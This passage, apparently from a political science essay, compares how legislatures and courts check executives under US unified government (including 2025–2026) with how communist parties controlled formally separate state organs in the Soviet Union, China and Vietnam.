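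The New Deal evidence is less clear. Roosevelt won a landslide in November 1936, and by the following spring the Court was upholding economic regulations like those it had recently struck down. The usual example is a state minimum wage law, which the Court upheld by five votes to four in March 1937. Justice Owen Roberts voted to uphold it, though he had voted against a similar law the year before. He cast that vote in private in December 1936, before Roosevelt announced his plan to enlarge the Court, so the plan cannot have caused the switch. The election result may have caused it, or Roberts may have had legal reasons.

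Roosevelt changed the Supreme Court more thoroughly by filling ordinary vacancies than by trying to add seats, which the Senate refused to allow. By the end of 1941 he had appointed seven of the nine justices. A party that keeps winning elections can reshape a court this way without threatening it.

### What a low count can mean

In all these counts, a low number of conflicts may reflect agreement, anticipation or surrender. Suppose a president considers forty measures in a year, and a researcher records two conflicts with Congress. Congress may have objected to only those two measures. It may instead have objected to twenty, and the president abandoned eighteen because he expected to lose. Or it may have objected to twenty, and the president went ahead with all of them while Congress resisted only two. Congress was a powerful check in the second case and a very weak one in the third, where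 eighteen measures it opposed took effect, but the researcher records two conflicts in both.

Agreement plausibly explains some of the missing oversight. McGrath (2012) analyzed committee hearings from 1947 to 2006 and argued that committees hold them mainly when their policy preferences differ from an agency's and when hearings are easy to arrange. A committee that agrees with an agency has less reason to watch it. But people who share an aim can still overlook the same mistake, as happened with the telephone records.

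The prospect of divided government may also affect the executive before divided government begins. Lee describes studies which claim that agencies under unified government hurry to finish the president's preferred rules before his opponents gain a chamber of Congress. If so, comparing periods of unified and divided government does not fully separate their effects.

### Unified government from 2025 to 2026

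Republicans gained control of the presidency and both chambers of Congress in January 2025. Their majorities were small. According to Financial Express' *US Midterms 2026* (2026), they held the Senate 53 to 47 and, just before the 2026 midterms, the House 218 to 212.

The House Oversight Committee devoted much of its work in 2025 to the previous president, Joe Biden. It investigated whether his aides had hidden his decline and used a machine to sign official documents without his approval. This resembles the backward-looking oversight that MacDonald and McGrath found, but it seems to have had a more partisan purpose than the cooperation with agencies they describe.

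Congress did much less about President Trump's dismissal of more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who look for waste and misconduct inside agencies. The law required him to give Congress thirty days' notice and his reasons. Senator Grassley, a Republican, joined a Democrat in asking for the reasons, but Congress did not restore the officials to their posts. Trump's administration also withheld money that Congress had voted to spend, which the GAO found illegal in several cases. In July 2025 Congress approved some of Trump's cuts, canceling about $9 billion, mostly for foreign aid and public broadcasting, though two Republican senators voted against the measure. This fits the party argument well, since the laws protected Congress's own access to information and its control of spending.

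Republican senators sometimes voted against their party, but often when it could win without them. Three voted against Pete Hegseth as defense secretary in January 2025, and three voted against Trump's main tax and spending bill that July. With 53 seats, Republicans could lose up to three votes and still win with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Leaders may have let members with difficult elections or strong objections vote no once they had enough votes to win, so these defections are weak evidence of a real check.

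Tariffs caused a more serious disagreement. In April 2025 four Republican senators helped pass a resolution ending the emergency Trump had declared so that he could tax Canadian imports, but House leaders prevented a vote on it. In February 2026 six House Republicans helped pass a similar resolution, but its majority was far too small to override a veto.

In January 2026 five Republican senators voted to advance a resolution barring further military action in Venezuela without Congress's approval. Trump said they should never be elected again. Within a week two of them had changed sides, and the resolution failed. The two said the administration had given them assurances about its plans, so they may have won a concession, or they may have yielded to a threat. It is hard to tell which, even though the votes were public and only a few days apart.

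Threats like Trump's were credible because he influenced Republican nominations. In Texas he backed Ken Paxton against the sitting Republican senator, John Cornyn, according to Outlook India's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026). Paxton won the nomination and then lost the seat to a Democrat. A president may accept such a loss if it makes other members of his party more obedient, even though it leaves the party with fewer seats.

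The clearest case against the party argument was the dispute over the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. Trump and House leaders opposed a bill to release the files. Four House Republicans joined every Democrat in signing a discharge petition, which forces a vote on a bill that leaders have blocked. Trump then dropped his opposition, and in November 2025 the House passed the bill 427 to 1. A researcher who looked only at the final vote would miss the months of conflict before it.

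During a long government shutdown in autumn 2025, Senate Republicans also rejected Trump's demand that they abolish the filibuster. Their reasons may have included loyalty to the Senate and an expectation that they would need the filibuster themselves when they lost their majority.

The Supreme Court has six justices appointed by Republican presidents, three of them by Trump. In 2025 it granted most of the administration's emergency requests to suspend lower court rulings. That June the six Republican appointees outvoted the three Democratic appointees to limit judges' power to block a policy across the whole country. But the administration lost other important cases:

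| Date | Ruling against the administration | Vote | Republican appointees in the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Blocked deportations of a group of Venezuelans under a wartime law of 1798 | 7–2 | 4 of 6 |
| December 2025 | Refused to allow the use of the National Guard in the Chicago area | 6–3 | 3 of 6 |
| February 2026 | Struck down tariffs imposed under an emergency powers law | 6–3 | 3 of 6 |

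In the tariff case, Chief Justice John Roberts and two of Trump's appointees, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, voted against him. His third appointee, Brett Kavanaugh, voted for him. These three rulings are not a fair sample of the Court's work, because any loss for the administration required at least two Republican appointees to vote against it. They do show that a party has less control over the judges it chooses than over legislators who need its nomination to seek another term.

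The tariff ruling is also the hardest of the three to reconcile with the claim that courts can check national majorities only under divided government. A united Congress could have responded by passing a statute authorizing the tariffs. Trump instead used a different trade law, which allowed temporary tariffs without a vote. He might have lost a vote, because several Republicans had already opposed his tariffs. The government was unified in name but divided on tariffs, and the justices had much less to fear from it than their predecessors had from the Congress of 1868.

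Voters ended Republican control of Congress in November 2026. Democrats flipped nine Senate seats, the most in a midterm election since 1958, and won a 56 to 44 majority (Boston 25 News, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). By December 2, they had won at least 259 of the 435 House seats, with three races still undecided (Skinner, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*, 2026). High prices were a major cause. In exit polls, voters who thought the economy was bad favored Democrats (CBS News, *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*). Anger about corruption also played a part, but the result is consistent with Levinson and Pildes's view that voters seldom punish a party just for letting Congress lose power.

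Divided government begins when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and it will affect some checks much more than others. Democrats need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. With 259 House seats, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto. Removing Trump after an impeachment would also take 11 Republican senators. But the majority can open investigations and issue subpoenas without Republican votes, and CBS News reports that Democrats plan to examine how Trump and his family have grown richer since he returned to office.

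## How communist parties controlled separate state organs

Communist governments openly rejected the separation of powers. A few months after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, Reisner (1918) wrote in *Justice in the Proletarian State* that the principle was "wholly absent" from the new Soviet republic. He argued that capitalist states divide power to balance owners against workers, and that independent judges make class rule look impartial. In his view, the Soviet republic had nothing to balance because it rested on the workers and peasants alone. He thought it needed judges who shared the government's purpose and whom the people could elect and recall.

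Reisner's argument does not account for government mistakes. A court that exists to serve the government's purpose has little reason to object when officials misjudge a harvest or accuse the wrong man.

Later communist constitutions followed a doctrine lawyers call unified state power, which put all state power in an elected assembly that set up the other organs and could legally overrule them. Under the *Constitution (Fundamental Law) of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1977), the Supreme Soviet was the highest body of state authority and could deal with any matter within the union's jurisdiction. Kozerska and Scheffler (2023), in *State and Criminal Law of the East Central European Dictatorships*, describe the same pattern in Eastern Europe. Czechoslovakia's 1948 constitution, for example, let the National Assembly choose the members of the Supreme Court. Kozerska and Scheffler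 add that real power lay with the party leaders.

Communist states kept some organs separate from the assembly. *The Stalin Constitution* (1936) had separate chapters for the highest organs of state authority, for the government, and for the courts and the procuracy. The procuracy prosecuted crimes and also supervised whether officials and courts obeyed the law. Assemblies, ministries and courts had their own members and procedures, but nobody designed them to restrain one another as equals, so party-states are precedents for separate organs without a separation of powers.

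Soviet lawyers thought supervision was better than checks and balances. Partlett's *The Historical Roots of Socialist Law* explains that a procurator who found an unlawful order could send a "protest" to the agency that had issued it. The agency did not have to obey, but it nearly always did, because the procurator could take the matter to its superiors. Procurators answered only to higher procurators, so a provincial leader had no formal power over them. They could be a real check on him, but they did not supervise the leaders in Moscow. Partlett traces this system to the tsars, so the party did not invent all of the central control it used.

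### Appointments

A party committee could control a state organ by deciding who served in it, without breaking any of the organ's rules. For posts on its *nomenklatura* list, the committee chose or approved a candidate. The body with the legal power to fill the post, such as an assembly or ministry, then made the formal appointment.

The Bolsheviks were controlling appointments in a similar way before they had such lists. The Congress of Soviets legally elected the All-Russia Central Executive Committee, which acted for it between meetings. In late November 1919, before the next congress met, Lenin (1919) set out who should sit on the committee. He wanted fewer intellectuals and many more workers and peasants. By 1961 the published rules of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (CPSU) gave its Central Committee the task of selecting and appointing leading officials.

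The party could also use the lists to end a career. The 1936 constitution declared judges independent and subject only to the law, but the Supreme Soviet elected Supreme Court judges to five-year terms. A judge who wanted another term needed the party's approval again.

### Party groups and discipline

Party members inside an elected body formed a group that took orders from an outside party committee. Under the CPSU's *Constitution of the Communist Party of the USSR* (1925), three members were enough to form such a group in a soviet (an elected council), a trade union or a cooperative. The committee could add or remove members of the group. Once the group had decided a question, all its members had to "vote solidly together" in the full meeting.

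A rule like this can turn a minority into a large majority. Suppose 70 of an assembly's 100 members belong to the party. If 36 of them favor a bill and 34 oppose it, the group's decision obliges all 70 to vote for it, though as few as 36 of the assembly's members may want it. Under the Soviet rules, the group also had to follow any decision the party committee had already made, so a bill could pass even if nobody in the assembly wanted it.

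The 1925 rules allowed some argument. Members could discuss a controversial question freely until the party decided it, and a group that seriously disagreed with its committee was entitled to a second discussion, after which the committee made the final decision. The argument took place in party meetings, so an outsider watching the assembly might have seen none of it. At the Eighth Congress of Soviets, for example, Lenin spoke to the party group on December 21, 1920, and gave the government's report to the congress the next day, according to the contents list in Lenin (1965).

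Members who disobeyed faced penalties ranging from a reprimand to removal from responsible state work and expulsion from the party. In the worst cases, the party also reported the offense to the administrative and judicial authorities. Members could not easily defend disobedience by quoting Marx, because the party's "operating commands" were its own decisions rather than the classics of Marxism-Leninism, according to the introduction to *Resolutions and decisions of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union*. The CPSU's 1986 rules still required members to carry out its policy "firmly and undeviatingly."

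Party discipline also bound together governments that were formally separate. In March 1919, Ukraine, Latvia, Lithuania and Byelorussia each had a Soviet republic. The Russian Communist Party's Eighth Congress accepted this in *Centralization of the Communist Party* but insisted on one centralized party with a single Central Committee over all of them. According to a Soviet editors' note on Wikirouge's *Eighth Congress of the RCP(b)*, which is hostile to the opposition, the congress also defeated a group of Bolsheviks led by Sapronov and Osinsky that denied the party's leading role in the soviets.

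### Leaders with several offices

Leonid Brezhnev, the party's general secretary, led most of the bodies that handled the Soviet constitution of 1977 before its adoption. He chaired the commission that drafted it. In May the party's Central Committee approved the draft, and the Presidium, which acted for the Supreme Soviet between sessions, released it for public discussion. The edition for this discussion, the USSR Constitutional Commission's *Constitution (fundamental law) of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1977), had a print run of a million copies.

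That same month the Central Committee dropped the Presidium's chairman, Nikolai Podgorny, from the Politburo, the small group of leaders at the top of the party. In June Brezhnev, the party's general secretary, also became chairman of the Presidium. The title page of Brezhnev (1977), *On the Draft Constitution (Fundamental Law)*, his report to the Supreme Soviet that October, lists him as head of the party, the Presidium and the drafting commission. The Supreme Soviet adopted the constitution on the last day of its four-day session. As chairman of the Presidium, Brezhnev was very unlikely to object to a text he had approved as general secretary.

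Chinese leaders also held overlapping party and state posts. Li (2019), in *Political-Legal Order and the Curious Double Character of China's Courts*, describes a small party group on legal affairs that Mao Zedong's leadership set up in 1958. Its members included a deputy premier and the heads of the police ministry, the Supreme People's Court and the national procuratorate (the prosecutors' office). A party group on judicial reform, founded in 2003, also drew members from a committee of the national legislature.

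### Party committees above the courts

China's Central Political-Legal Committee is a party body that supervises the courts, the police and the procuratorates. Similar committees operate at each level of government down to the county. Peng Zhen, its first director, described it as the party leadership's adviser, organizer and secretary. It had to propose policy, coordinate the legal institutions and carry out the tasks the leadership gave it.

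Much of this work is setting general policy. In 2003, for example, Beijing's committee allowed procurators to drop minor cases, and courts to waive punishment, if the offender showed remorse, made amends to the victim and won the victim's forgiveness. Party control of a court can therefore make judgments more lenient, and it lets a committee change how judges apply the law without going through the legislature.

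The committees also settle disputes between state organs. In 1997 China's courts and procuratorates disagreed about whether judges could sit higher than prosecutors, and whether prosecutors had to stand when judges entered. The procuratorates objected because they had the same rank as the courts. The Central Political-Legal Committee decided that judges could sit on a raised bench in the middle of the courtroom, and that everyone would stay seated when the judges came in but stand for the verdict.

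Rank causes more serious trouble when a court needs another organ's help. Li explains that a Chinese court cannot compel a state body of equal or higher rank to obey it without the party's authorization. In 1999 the Supreme People's Court complained to the party leadership that banks, tax offices and registries were not helping it enforce judgments. The leadership passed the complaint on to those bodies but gave the courts no new authority. In 2010 the court announced an agreement with 19 party and state bodies, which promised to help but accepted no binding duty.

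### Instructions in a single case

Party leaders also decided individual cases. Abdulin (2016), in *The role of the Communist party in judicial administration (1930-1970)*, found that Soviet party leaders often gave judges guidelines for particular cases and sometimes set the time and place of a trial. The practice continued after 1970. In June 1978, according to Politburo minutes that became public after the Soviet collapse, the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, discussed with his colleagues where to try the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky and predicted a severe sentence, perhaps fifteen years. In July the court sentenced Shcharansky to thirteen years. Andropov may have been making an informed guess about the sentence, but he probably did not expect the judges to resist the party leadership.

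Chinese party committees once routinely approved criminal judgments. The practice began in the areas the party controlled in the 1930s and continued after it took over the country in 1949. The leadership ended it in 1979 but kept the power to intervene in cases it cared about. Under a procedure called case coordination, a political-legal committee summons the officials handling a case and hears their reports. Once they agree, it sends each institution a memo with its opinion. Li cites Qianjiang, in Hubei province, where the committee told a court to imprison every defendant, without probation, in a handful of cases about selling tobacco without a license.

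The memo gives no legal reasons, and courts must not cite it. Some instructions are also vague. A judge told to "handle the case with caution according to the law" has to work out what the committee wants. If he ignores the instruction or guesses wrong, he risks public criticism, a transfer or dismissal.

In several cases that came to light in the 2000s, courts had convicted innocent people of murder after local committees coordinated the prosecution. Police, procurators and judges are supposed to test the same evidence in turn. If they agree on the result at a meeting before the trial, the trial is unlikely to catch an error the police made. In 2013 the Central Political-Legal Committee told local committees not to coordinate cases with unclear facts or weak evidence, and not to give specific opinions on the substance of a case in "normal circumstances." The second instruction still allowed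 them to give such opinions in other circumstances. Li points out that no rule allowed a court to refuse an improper instruction from a senior party leader.

### A campaign against currency fraud

In 1998 China's party leadership began a campaign against people who bought foreign currency with false documents. The leadership wanted to stop smuggling and strengthen the central government's control of the economy. The legislature, the Supreme People's Court, the procuratorates and the police all took part.

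The court acted before the legislature, although Li describes it as following the legislature. On August 28 the court issued an interpretation on how judges should punish currency fraud and illegal currency trading under existing law. The standing committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, did not create a specific crime of fraudulently buying foreign currency until December 29. Normally a legislature defines a crime and the courts then interpret the definition. The order mattered less here because both organs were responding to the same campaign.

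The party then called the court, the national procuratorate and the police ministry to a joint meeting. They agreed on which agency would investigate which cases, what the crime covered and how severely to punish it. The resulting memo went to courts, procuratorates and police forces across the country in 1999.

A defendant in China's anti-fraud campaign who thought the police had stretched the definition of the crime had little hope on appeal, because the trial judge worked under a supreme court that had already settled the definition with the police. Other governments also coordinate campaigns against fraud, and China's new law was public, but the weakness of appeals set China's campaign apart.

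### Why the party kept the organs apart

China had tried a more concentrated system before 1954. Under its transitional constitution of 1949, the State Council, the country's cabinet, held some legislative power and in practice supervised the courts and the procuratorate. Mao complained that this system was bureaucratic and that information from the institutions reached him too slowly for him to oversee important state business.

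Mao supervised the drafting of the 1954 constitution. It divided state power among the National People's Congress, which made laws, the State Council, which administered them, the courts, which decided disputes, and the procuratorate, which looked for violations by officials and citizens. Li calls the arrangement among them "supervised checks and balances". At the same time, the party set up its own legal committee, which reviewed how the legal institutions divided their work and checked one another.

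The leaders therefore had a practical reason to let one organ watch another. A procurator who reports corrupt officials is useful to a leader who cannot monitor every county, as long as the procurator does not investigate the leader. Mao also did not want a rival source of policy, and when he created the small party groups in 1958, he insisted that there was only one institution for "political design, not two."

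Separate organs also let officials specialize. Under the CPSU's 1961 rules, party organizations were not allowed to act in place of government bodies or merge their functions with them. A party committee that ran every factory and tried every criminal case would have no time to govern, and people would blame it for every failure.

The Chinese party also kept up the appearance of independent courts. The 1954 constitution promised that courts would judge independently and answer only to the law. Li thinks the party never kept this promise. The 1982 constitution protected courts from interference by administrative organs, social organizations and individuals, but the party belonged to none of these categories, so the clause did not bar it from interfering. Ordinary judgments also hid party committees' instructions, so the public saw only a court applying the law.

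Communist leaders still used law to govern. In *Vyshinskii on the New Law*, Vyshinskii called the dictatorship of the proletariat "authority unlimited by any statutes whatever," but he insisted that it made laws and demanded obedience to them. Stalin's government needed local officials to follow central rules, even though its leaders could change or ignore those rules.

Keeping the organs separate also made them depend more on the party. A Chinese court cannot command a bank or a ministry, so it has to ask the party for help when it needs one of them to act. A court and a procuratorate that cannot agree also have to ask the party for help. The party's power to override the checks between organs therefore comes partly from those checks.

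### China since 2018, and Vietnam

Communist parties still rule China, Laos, North Korea and Vietnam without electoral competition. In *Parties as Governments in Eurasia, 1913–1991*, Sablin and Moniz Bandeira describe such ruling parties as having merged with government. China's leaders sought more separation in 1988, when they decided to dissolve party departments that duplicated state agencies, but the political crisis of 1989 soon cut the reform short.

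Under Xi Jinping the party has moved the other way and merged more closely with the state. A constitutional amendment in March 2018 described party leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism. It also created the National Supervisory Commission, a state organ that investigates officials and shares its offices and staff with the party's discipline commission. Party departments took over some state functions that year. For example, the Organization Department began managing the civil service, and the Propaganda Department began regulating film and publishing.

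In 2023 the Chinese Communist Party set up a Central Financial Commission and a Central Science and Technology Commission to direct policy in fields that government ministries had largely managed. A year later the legislature revised the law on the State Council to require the council to uphold the party's leadership. In parts of the executive, the party now does openly what it used to do through groups and committees. The courts remain separate organs, and political-legal committees still supervise them.

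Vietnam's leaders have more often divided power among themselves. Under the country's 2013 constitution, state power is unified, but the organs that exercise legislative, executive and judicial power are meant to control one another. By custom, different people have usually held the posts of party general secretary, state president, prime minister and chair of the National Assembly. All four normally sit in the party's Politburo, so the prime minister and the assembly's chair may restrain each other, if at all, mainly as rivals within one party leadership.

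Despite this custom, strong leaders and leaders facing a sudden vacancy have combined posts. After the president died in 2018, General Secretary Nguyen Phu Trong took over the presidency and held both offices until 2021. To Lam was already president when he became general secretary in August 2024, and he kept both posts until that October.

### Rules and their use

Party rules are good evidence of what a committee could do to a judge or a deputy, but poor evidence of how often it did so. A judge who shares the committee's views, or can guess what it wants, may rule that way without any contact from the committee, so no archive will hold a record of an instruction.

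Researchers cannot count party instructions to Chinese courts by reading judgments, because courts must not cite them. The cases that become public are unusual, such as those involving famous dissidents, wrongful murder convictions or campaigns the leadership cared about. They probably make party interference look more common than it was in ordinary courts. Li thinks Chinese judges decide most disputes without interference, because the party has no stake in them.

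The Chinese leadership told local party committees in 1990 not to interfere too much in the details of legal work, and in 2013 it restricted their role in individual cases. The need for a second order suggests that the committees had kept interfering in the courts.

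## How legislatures and courts behaved in party-states

Legislatures in party-states almost never voted down a measure the party leadership wanted, and courts rarely acquitted defendants. But deputies got roads repaired, ministries fought over the wording of bills, and Chinese judges sometimes ruled against officials. Scholars disagree about how much such activity limited party leaders.

### Voting in the Supreme Soviet

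For most of its history the Supreme Soviet voted unanimously. The few known exceptions include three disagreements over procedure at its first session, in 1938. Another came in 1955, when an elderly deputy abstained, apparently out of shock at the news that Prime Minister Georgy Malenkov was resigning.

Deputies in the Soviet parliament began openly opposing laws in October 1988, more than three years after Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary. Of about 1,350 deputies present, 13 voted against restrictions on demonstrations and 31 voted against letting special troops search homes and suppress protests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glasnost Spreads to Soviet Parliament as Lawmakers Cast Unheard-Of Vote*. Both measures passed. Veteran journalists and politicians could not remember even a small vote against a bill since the 1920s.

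Deputies voted by raising their hands, and photographers rushed down the aisles to record the dissenters. Anyone who disagreed with the leaders had to do so in front of them, with no hope of winning, so unanimous votes are poor evidence of what deputies thought.

Voting records also omit changes that deputies obtained before a vote. In May 1988 an open debate about cooperatives, then a new kind of small business, led the government to reconsider heavy taxes on them, and the disputed measure never came to a vote. Arseny Zverev, a finance minister under Stalin and Khrushchev, recalled that he always expected "surprises" from the commissions that examined his budget. But a surprise about one part of a budget is much less serious than a refusal to pass the whole budget.

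### Dissent in the National People's Congress

Delegates to China's National People's Congress (NPC), which has nearly 3,000 members and normally meets once a year, have dissented far more often. Five proposals did unusually badly:

| Year | Proposal | Against | Abstained or did not vote | Share in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Lawmaking powers for the Shenzhen special economic zone | 274 | 805 | about 60% |
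| 1992 | Three Gorges dam | 177 | 689 | 67% |
| 1993 | Li Tieying's appointment as state councilor | 722 | 137 | 70% |
| 1997 | Annual report of the national procuratorate | 675 | 424 | 60% |
| 2013 | Members of the environment committee | 850 | 125 | 67% |

All five passed. Li Tieying, a Politburo member, was the only candidate for his post, according to the Los Angeles Times' *722 in China's Docile Congress Break Ranks* (1993). Observers know of no measure that China's full congress has ever rejected.

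China's National People's Congress (NPC) began using anonymous electronic voting machines in 1990. The China Project's *Xi Jinping is gaining support from Party elites, the numbers say* (2021) says the machines encouraged some delegates to vote no or abstain. But The Independent's *Congress protests at China's rising crime*, which covers the 1997 vote, says people widely assumed that the government could find out how any delegate had voted. If delegates assumed this too, the counts of no votes and abstentions understate their discontent.

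The dispute over the Three Gorges dam shows how little dissent by many delegates could achieve. In March 1989, 272 delegates petitioned the National People's Congress to postpone the dam until the next century. The meeting never formally considered the petition, according to Probe International (1994), a group that campaigned against the dam. The government postponed the project that spring, when high inflation gave it another reason to wait, but soon revived the plan.

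By the time China's legislature voted on the Three Gorges Dam in 1992, the party leadership had made its decision. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that major proposals went to the legislature only after top leaders had agreed that they should pass. Delegates could discuss the dam in small groups, but the full congress held no debate. When a delegate, Huang Shunxing, stood and shouted an objection, the voting continued. He told reporters that officials had refused to let him speak. The Los Angeles Times' *Huge Yangtze River Dam OKd by China's Parliament* (1992) reported that the authorities tolerated Huang because he had defected from Taiwan, and that an ordinary delegate would have faced sharp punishment. A year after the vote, the government began a pilot project to resettle people from the area of the future reservoir. Human Rights Watch's *The Three Gorges Dam in China* gives estimates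 of between 1.1 and 1.6 million people to be displaced by the reservoir.

Delegates who dissent sometimes want the state to be tougher, rather than to defend citizens against it. In 1997 they were angry about crime and corruption, and many wanted harsher sentences and more executions. Their reasons are often unclear. Caixin Global (2017) reported that when 180 delegates voted against the Supreme People's Court's report in 2017, the legislature gave no details of their concerns.

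Dissent has nearly disappeared under Xi Jinping. In March 2013, when he became president, about a quarter of delegates withheld support from the Supreme People's Court's report. Only 1.5% did so in 2025, according to NPC Observer (2025), a website that follows the legislature, and 2.1% did so in 2026, according to Changhao (2026). Only one delegate voted against the government's report in 2026.

The China Project's headline treats the rising approval as growing support for Xi. That may be partly right, since his anti-corruption campaign addressed one of the delegates' main complaints. But delegates may also have become more afraid, or the party may have chosen more obedient ones. Vote totals cannot separate these explanations, and China does not publish how each delegate voted.

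The clearest refusal came from the NPC's Standing Committee, which handles most legislation between the NPC's annual meetings. In April 1999 the committee voted on a cabinet bill to replace road tolls with a fuel tax. The bill needed the votes of more than half the committee's 154 members and received 77, one too few. Only six members voted against it, while 42 abstained and 29 did not vote. The committee passed the bill that October, so the refusal delayed it by about six months.

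### Local favors and slow bills

Much of a Chinese delegate's work takes place outside meetings. In *Authoritarian Parochialism*, Manion (2013) surveyed 5,130 delegates to 49 township, county and municipal congresses in three provinces. When asked to name their most important responsibility, 50.4% chose solving practical problems for the public, while only 3.8% chose monitoring how officials enforce the law and 2.5% chose hearing the government's reports. In interviews, delegates talked about getting roads built, passing on complaints about pollution and helping families with jobs or health care.

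About 60% of these delegates thought a delegate should side with most constituents, while 23% thought they should obey the party because it understood constituents' interests best. Party members and non-members gave almost the same answers. The low support for obeying the party is surprising, because party-led committees decide who can stand for election and about 70% of delegates belong to the party.

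Delegates may have exaggerated how responsive they were, so Manion asked residents of some townships how often they contacted their delegates. The residents' answers roughly matched the delegates' reports. This makes the figures on contact more believable, but it cannot show what a delegate would do if constituents wanted one thing and the party committee insisted on another.

Manion attributes the delegates' local focus to the party's ban on organized opposition. A delegate cannot campaign against a policy, and voters cannot easily credit her for a vote because only the totals are public. But voters can see a new road, and the party does not mind her asking for one. Delegates have less say over larger questions of public spending. A member of one provincial standing committee complained that the congress could review only the official budget, although the spending outside it mattered more.

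China's national leaders often have trouble passing laws on time. The political scientist Rory Truex found that 48% of laws missed the deadline set in legislative plans and about 12% took more than ten years, according to his abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Authoritarian gridlock* (2018). He links these delays to divisions within the ruling coalition and to surges of public attention. One of his cases is the Food Safety Law, which the legislature passed in February 2009, months after contaminated milk powder made about 300,000 infants ill.

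Bills can also change substantially before they pass. In *Authoritarian Amendments*, Noble (2020) studied post-Soviet Russia, which has a dominant party but is not a party-state. He argues that many amendments to government bills come from disputes that ministries did not settle in cabinet, and that the losing side can use the legislature to reopen the argument. According to an account of this research in The Conversation, deputies may still be "impotent loyalists" who approve whatever the ministries agree on. An article in Riddle describes Russian deputies who surprised observers by criticizing a government bill, although the real dispute was between members of the executive and other powerful people.

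The pattern in China seems somewhat different. A comparison of 133 Chinese bills with the laws they became between 2008 and 2023 found more changes when party leaders and the public paid attention to a bill, and fewer when responsibility was split among many agencies. Agencies that disagree may block each other's amendments, or they may agree beforehand on a text that nobody wants to reopen. In both countries, an amended or delayed bill is weak evidence that legislators resisted the executive.

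### Acquittals and suits against officials

Chinese courts convicted about 1.16 million people in 2013 and acquitted 825, or roughly 7 in every 10,000 defendants, according to the Supreme People's Court. The political scientist Peter Solomon found that acquittals had once been fairly common in Soviet courts but had nearly vanished by the 1970s. He attributed much of the decline to superiors counting an acquittal as a failure by the investigator and the procurator. A judge who doubted the evidence therefore often sent the case back for further investigation, and the procurator could then drop it quietly.

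Judges could therefore stop acquitting people without any instruction from the party, and some innocent defendants escaped prison without an acquittal. Low acquittal rates also occur outside party-states. In the 2022 fiscal year, only 290 of about 72,000 US federal criminal defendants were acquitted at trial, mainly because most defendants pleaded guilty. An acquittal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which cases prosecutors bring, which they drop and how freely defendants can contest the charges.

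Suits against officials test more directly whether a court will rule against the state. Chinese citizens gained a general right to sue government agencies in October 1990. Legal scholars estimated in 2014 that plaintiffs won fewer than one in ten of these cases. Many others withdrew their suits, some because the agency offered a settlement and some because officials pressured them. The law also limits who can be sued. For example, a farmer can sue a county land office but not the party committee that instructed it.

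Lawsuits can help the central leadership even if their success rate is modest, because they reveal misconduct by local officials, as procurators' reports do. The leadership can let courts punish a county land office without letting them judge the leadership's own policies.

Success rates also leave out cases that courts refused to accept. In 2003 the high court of Guangxi, a region in southern China, told lower courts not to accept thirteen kinds of sensitive dispute for the time being. Suppose 1,000 people have good cases against officials, the courts turn away 800, and 60 of the remaining 200 win. The published success rate would be 30%, but only 6% of people with good cases would have won. In May 2015 China tried to reduce such refusals by requiring courts to register any complaint that met the formal criteria. Courts accepted about 220,000 suits against agencies that year, up from about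 142,000 in 2014, which suggests they had been turning many people away.

Kwai Hang Ng and Xin He, who spent years interviewing Chinese judges and observing their work, found that judges handled ordinary cases mainly as busy employees trying to get through their workload. When a case was politically sensitive or might provoke protests, they tended to consult their superiors, who could take it to the court's president or to a committee of senior judges. A judge can therefore have considerable freedom in divorce and debt cases but very little in a case that matters to local leaders. This difference is hard to see in averages across all cases, because ordinary disputes greatly outnumber sensitive ones.

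### Conflict inside one party

In the 1950s the political scientists Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski described communist states as totalitarian. They thought a single party with an official ideology controlled the police, the press and the economy so completely that no other group could act independently. Marxist theorists also denied that groups had serious conflicts, but on the grounds that workers shared the same real interests, which the party understood best.

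H. Gordon Skilling challenged both views in 1966. He argued that Soviet managers, military officers, economists, lawyers and writers had their own interests and sometimes influenced policy. In 1958, for example, Khrushchev proposed sending most teenagers to work before they could apply to a university. Scientists and educators objected, and the resulting law was weaker than his proposal.

William Odom, a critic of Skilling's approach, replied that these people worked in organizations that the party had created and staffed. He thought these organizations were more like departments competing for a director's favor than independent associations. This fairly describes their legal position, but departments can still persuade a director to change his mind.

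Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg studied similar conflicts among Chinese ministries and provinces in the 1980s, including those over the Three Gorges dam. Ministries, like courts, could not command bodies of equal rank, so a large project needed the agreement of many organizations. Officials responsible for flood control, electricity and shipping wanted different things from the dam, and Sichuan province faced most of the flooding and resettlement. Their bargaining helped delay the project for decades.

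In *The Constitutional Development and Operations of the National People's Congress*, Dowdle claimed that the NPC had recently become independent and influential, and that it was seeking the views of different social interests. The legal scholar Cohen also came to think that "rubber stamp" no longer described the NPC accurately, because of open struggles in the 1990s over laws on companies, securities and labor. He added that delegates could use the votes on annual reports to register dissatisfaction with how officials were applying the laws. The approval figures since 2013 make Dowdle's claim look premature, although bargaining over the details of laws may have continued in private.

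The evidence of bargaining strongly suggests that the organs of a party-state do not simply carry out one will. Ministries disagree, bills stall for years, and leaders change their plans after hearing objections. However, most of this conflict takes place before the top leaders have decided or while they are divided. Powerful critics in ministries, provinces and the legislature could not stop the Three Gorges dam once the leadership had united behind it.

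This argument can become circular, because if leaders abandon a plan after officials object, an observer can always conclude that the leaders were never really united. The 1989 postponement of the dam is ambiguous for this reason. A better test would be a case where the leadership had publicly committed itself and a state body still refused to comply for a long time. Such cases are very rare in party-states while the party's control is secure. The Supreme Soviet's first votes against laws came only after Gorbachev had called for more democracy, and two months later Uzbek legislators rejected their republic's budget, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported.

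Separate organs under one party can be useful without being able to check its leaders. Local delegates report on broken roads and angry villagers. Courts and ministries develop expertise, and bargaining among them can expose a badly designed policy before it takes effect. The organs can also sometimes check each other, as the Standing Committee did when it delayed the cabinet's fuel tax. But leaders can value the organs' information and still ignore it, and the organs have no reliable way to stop them.

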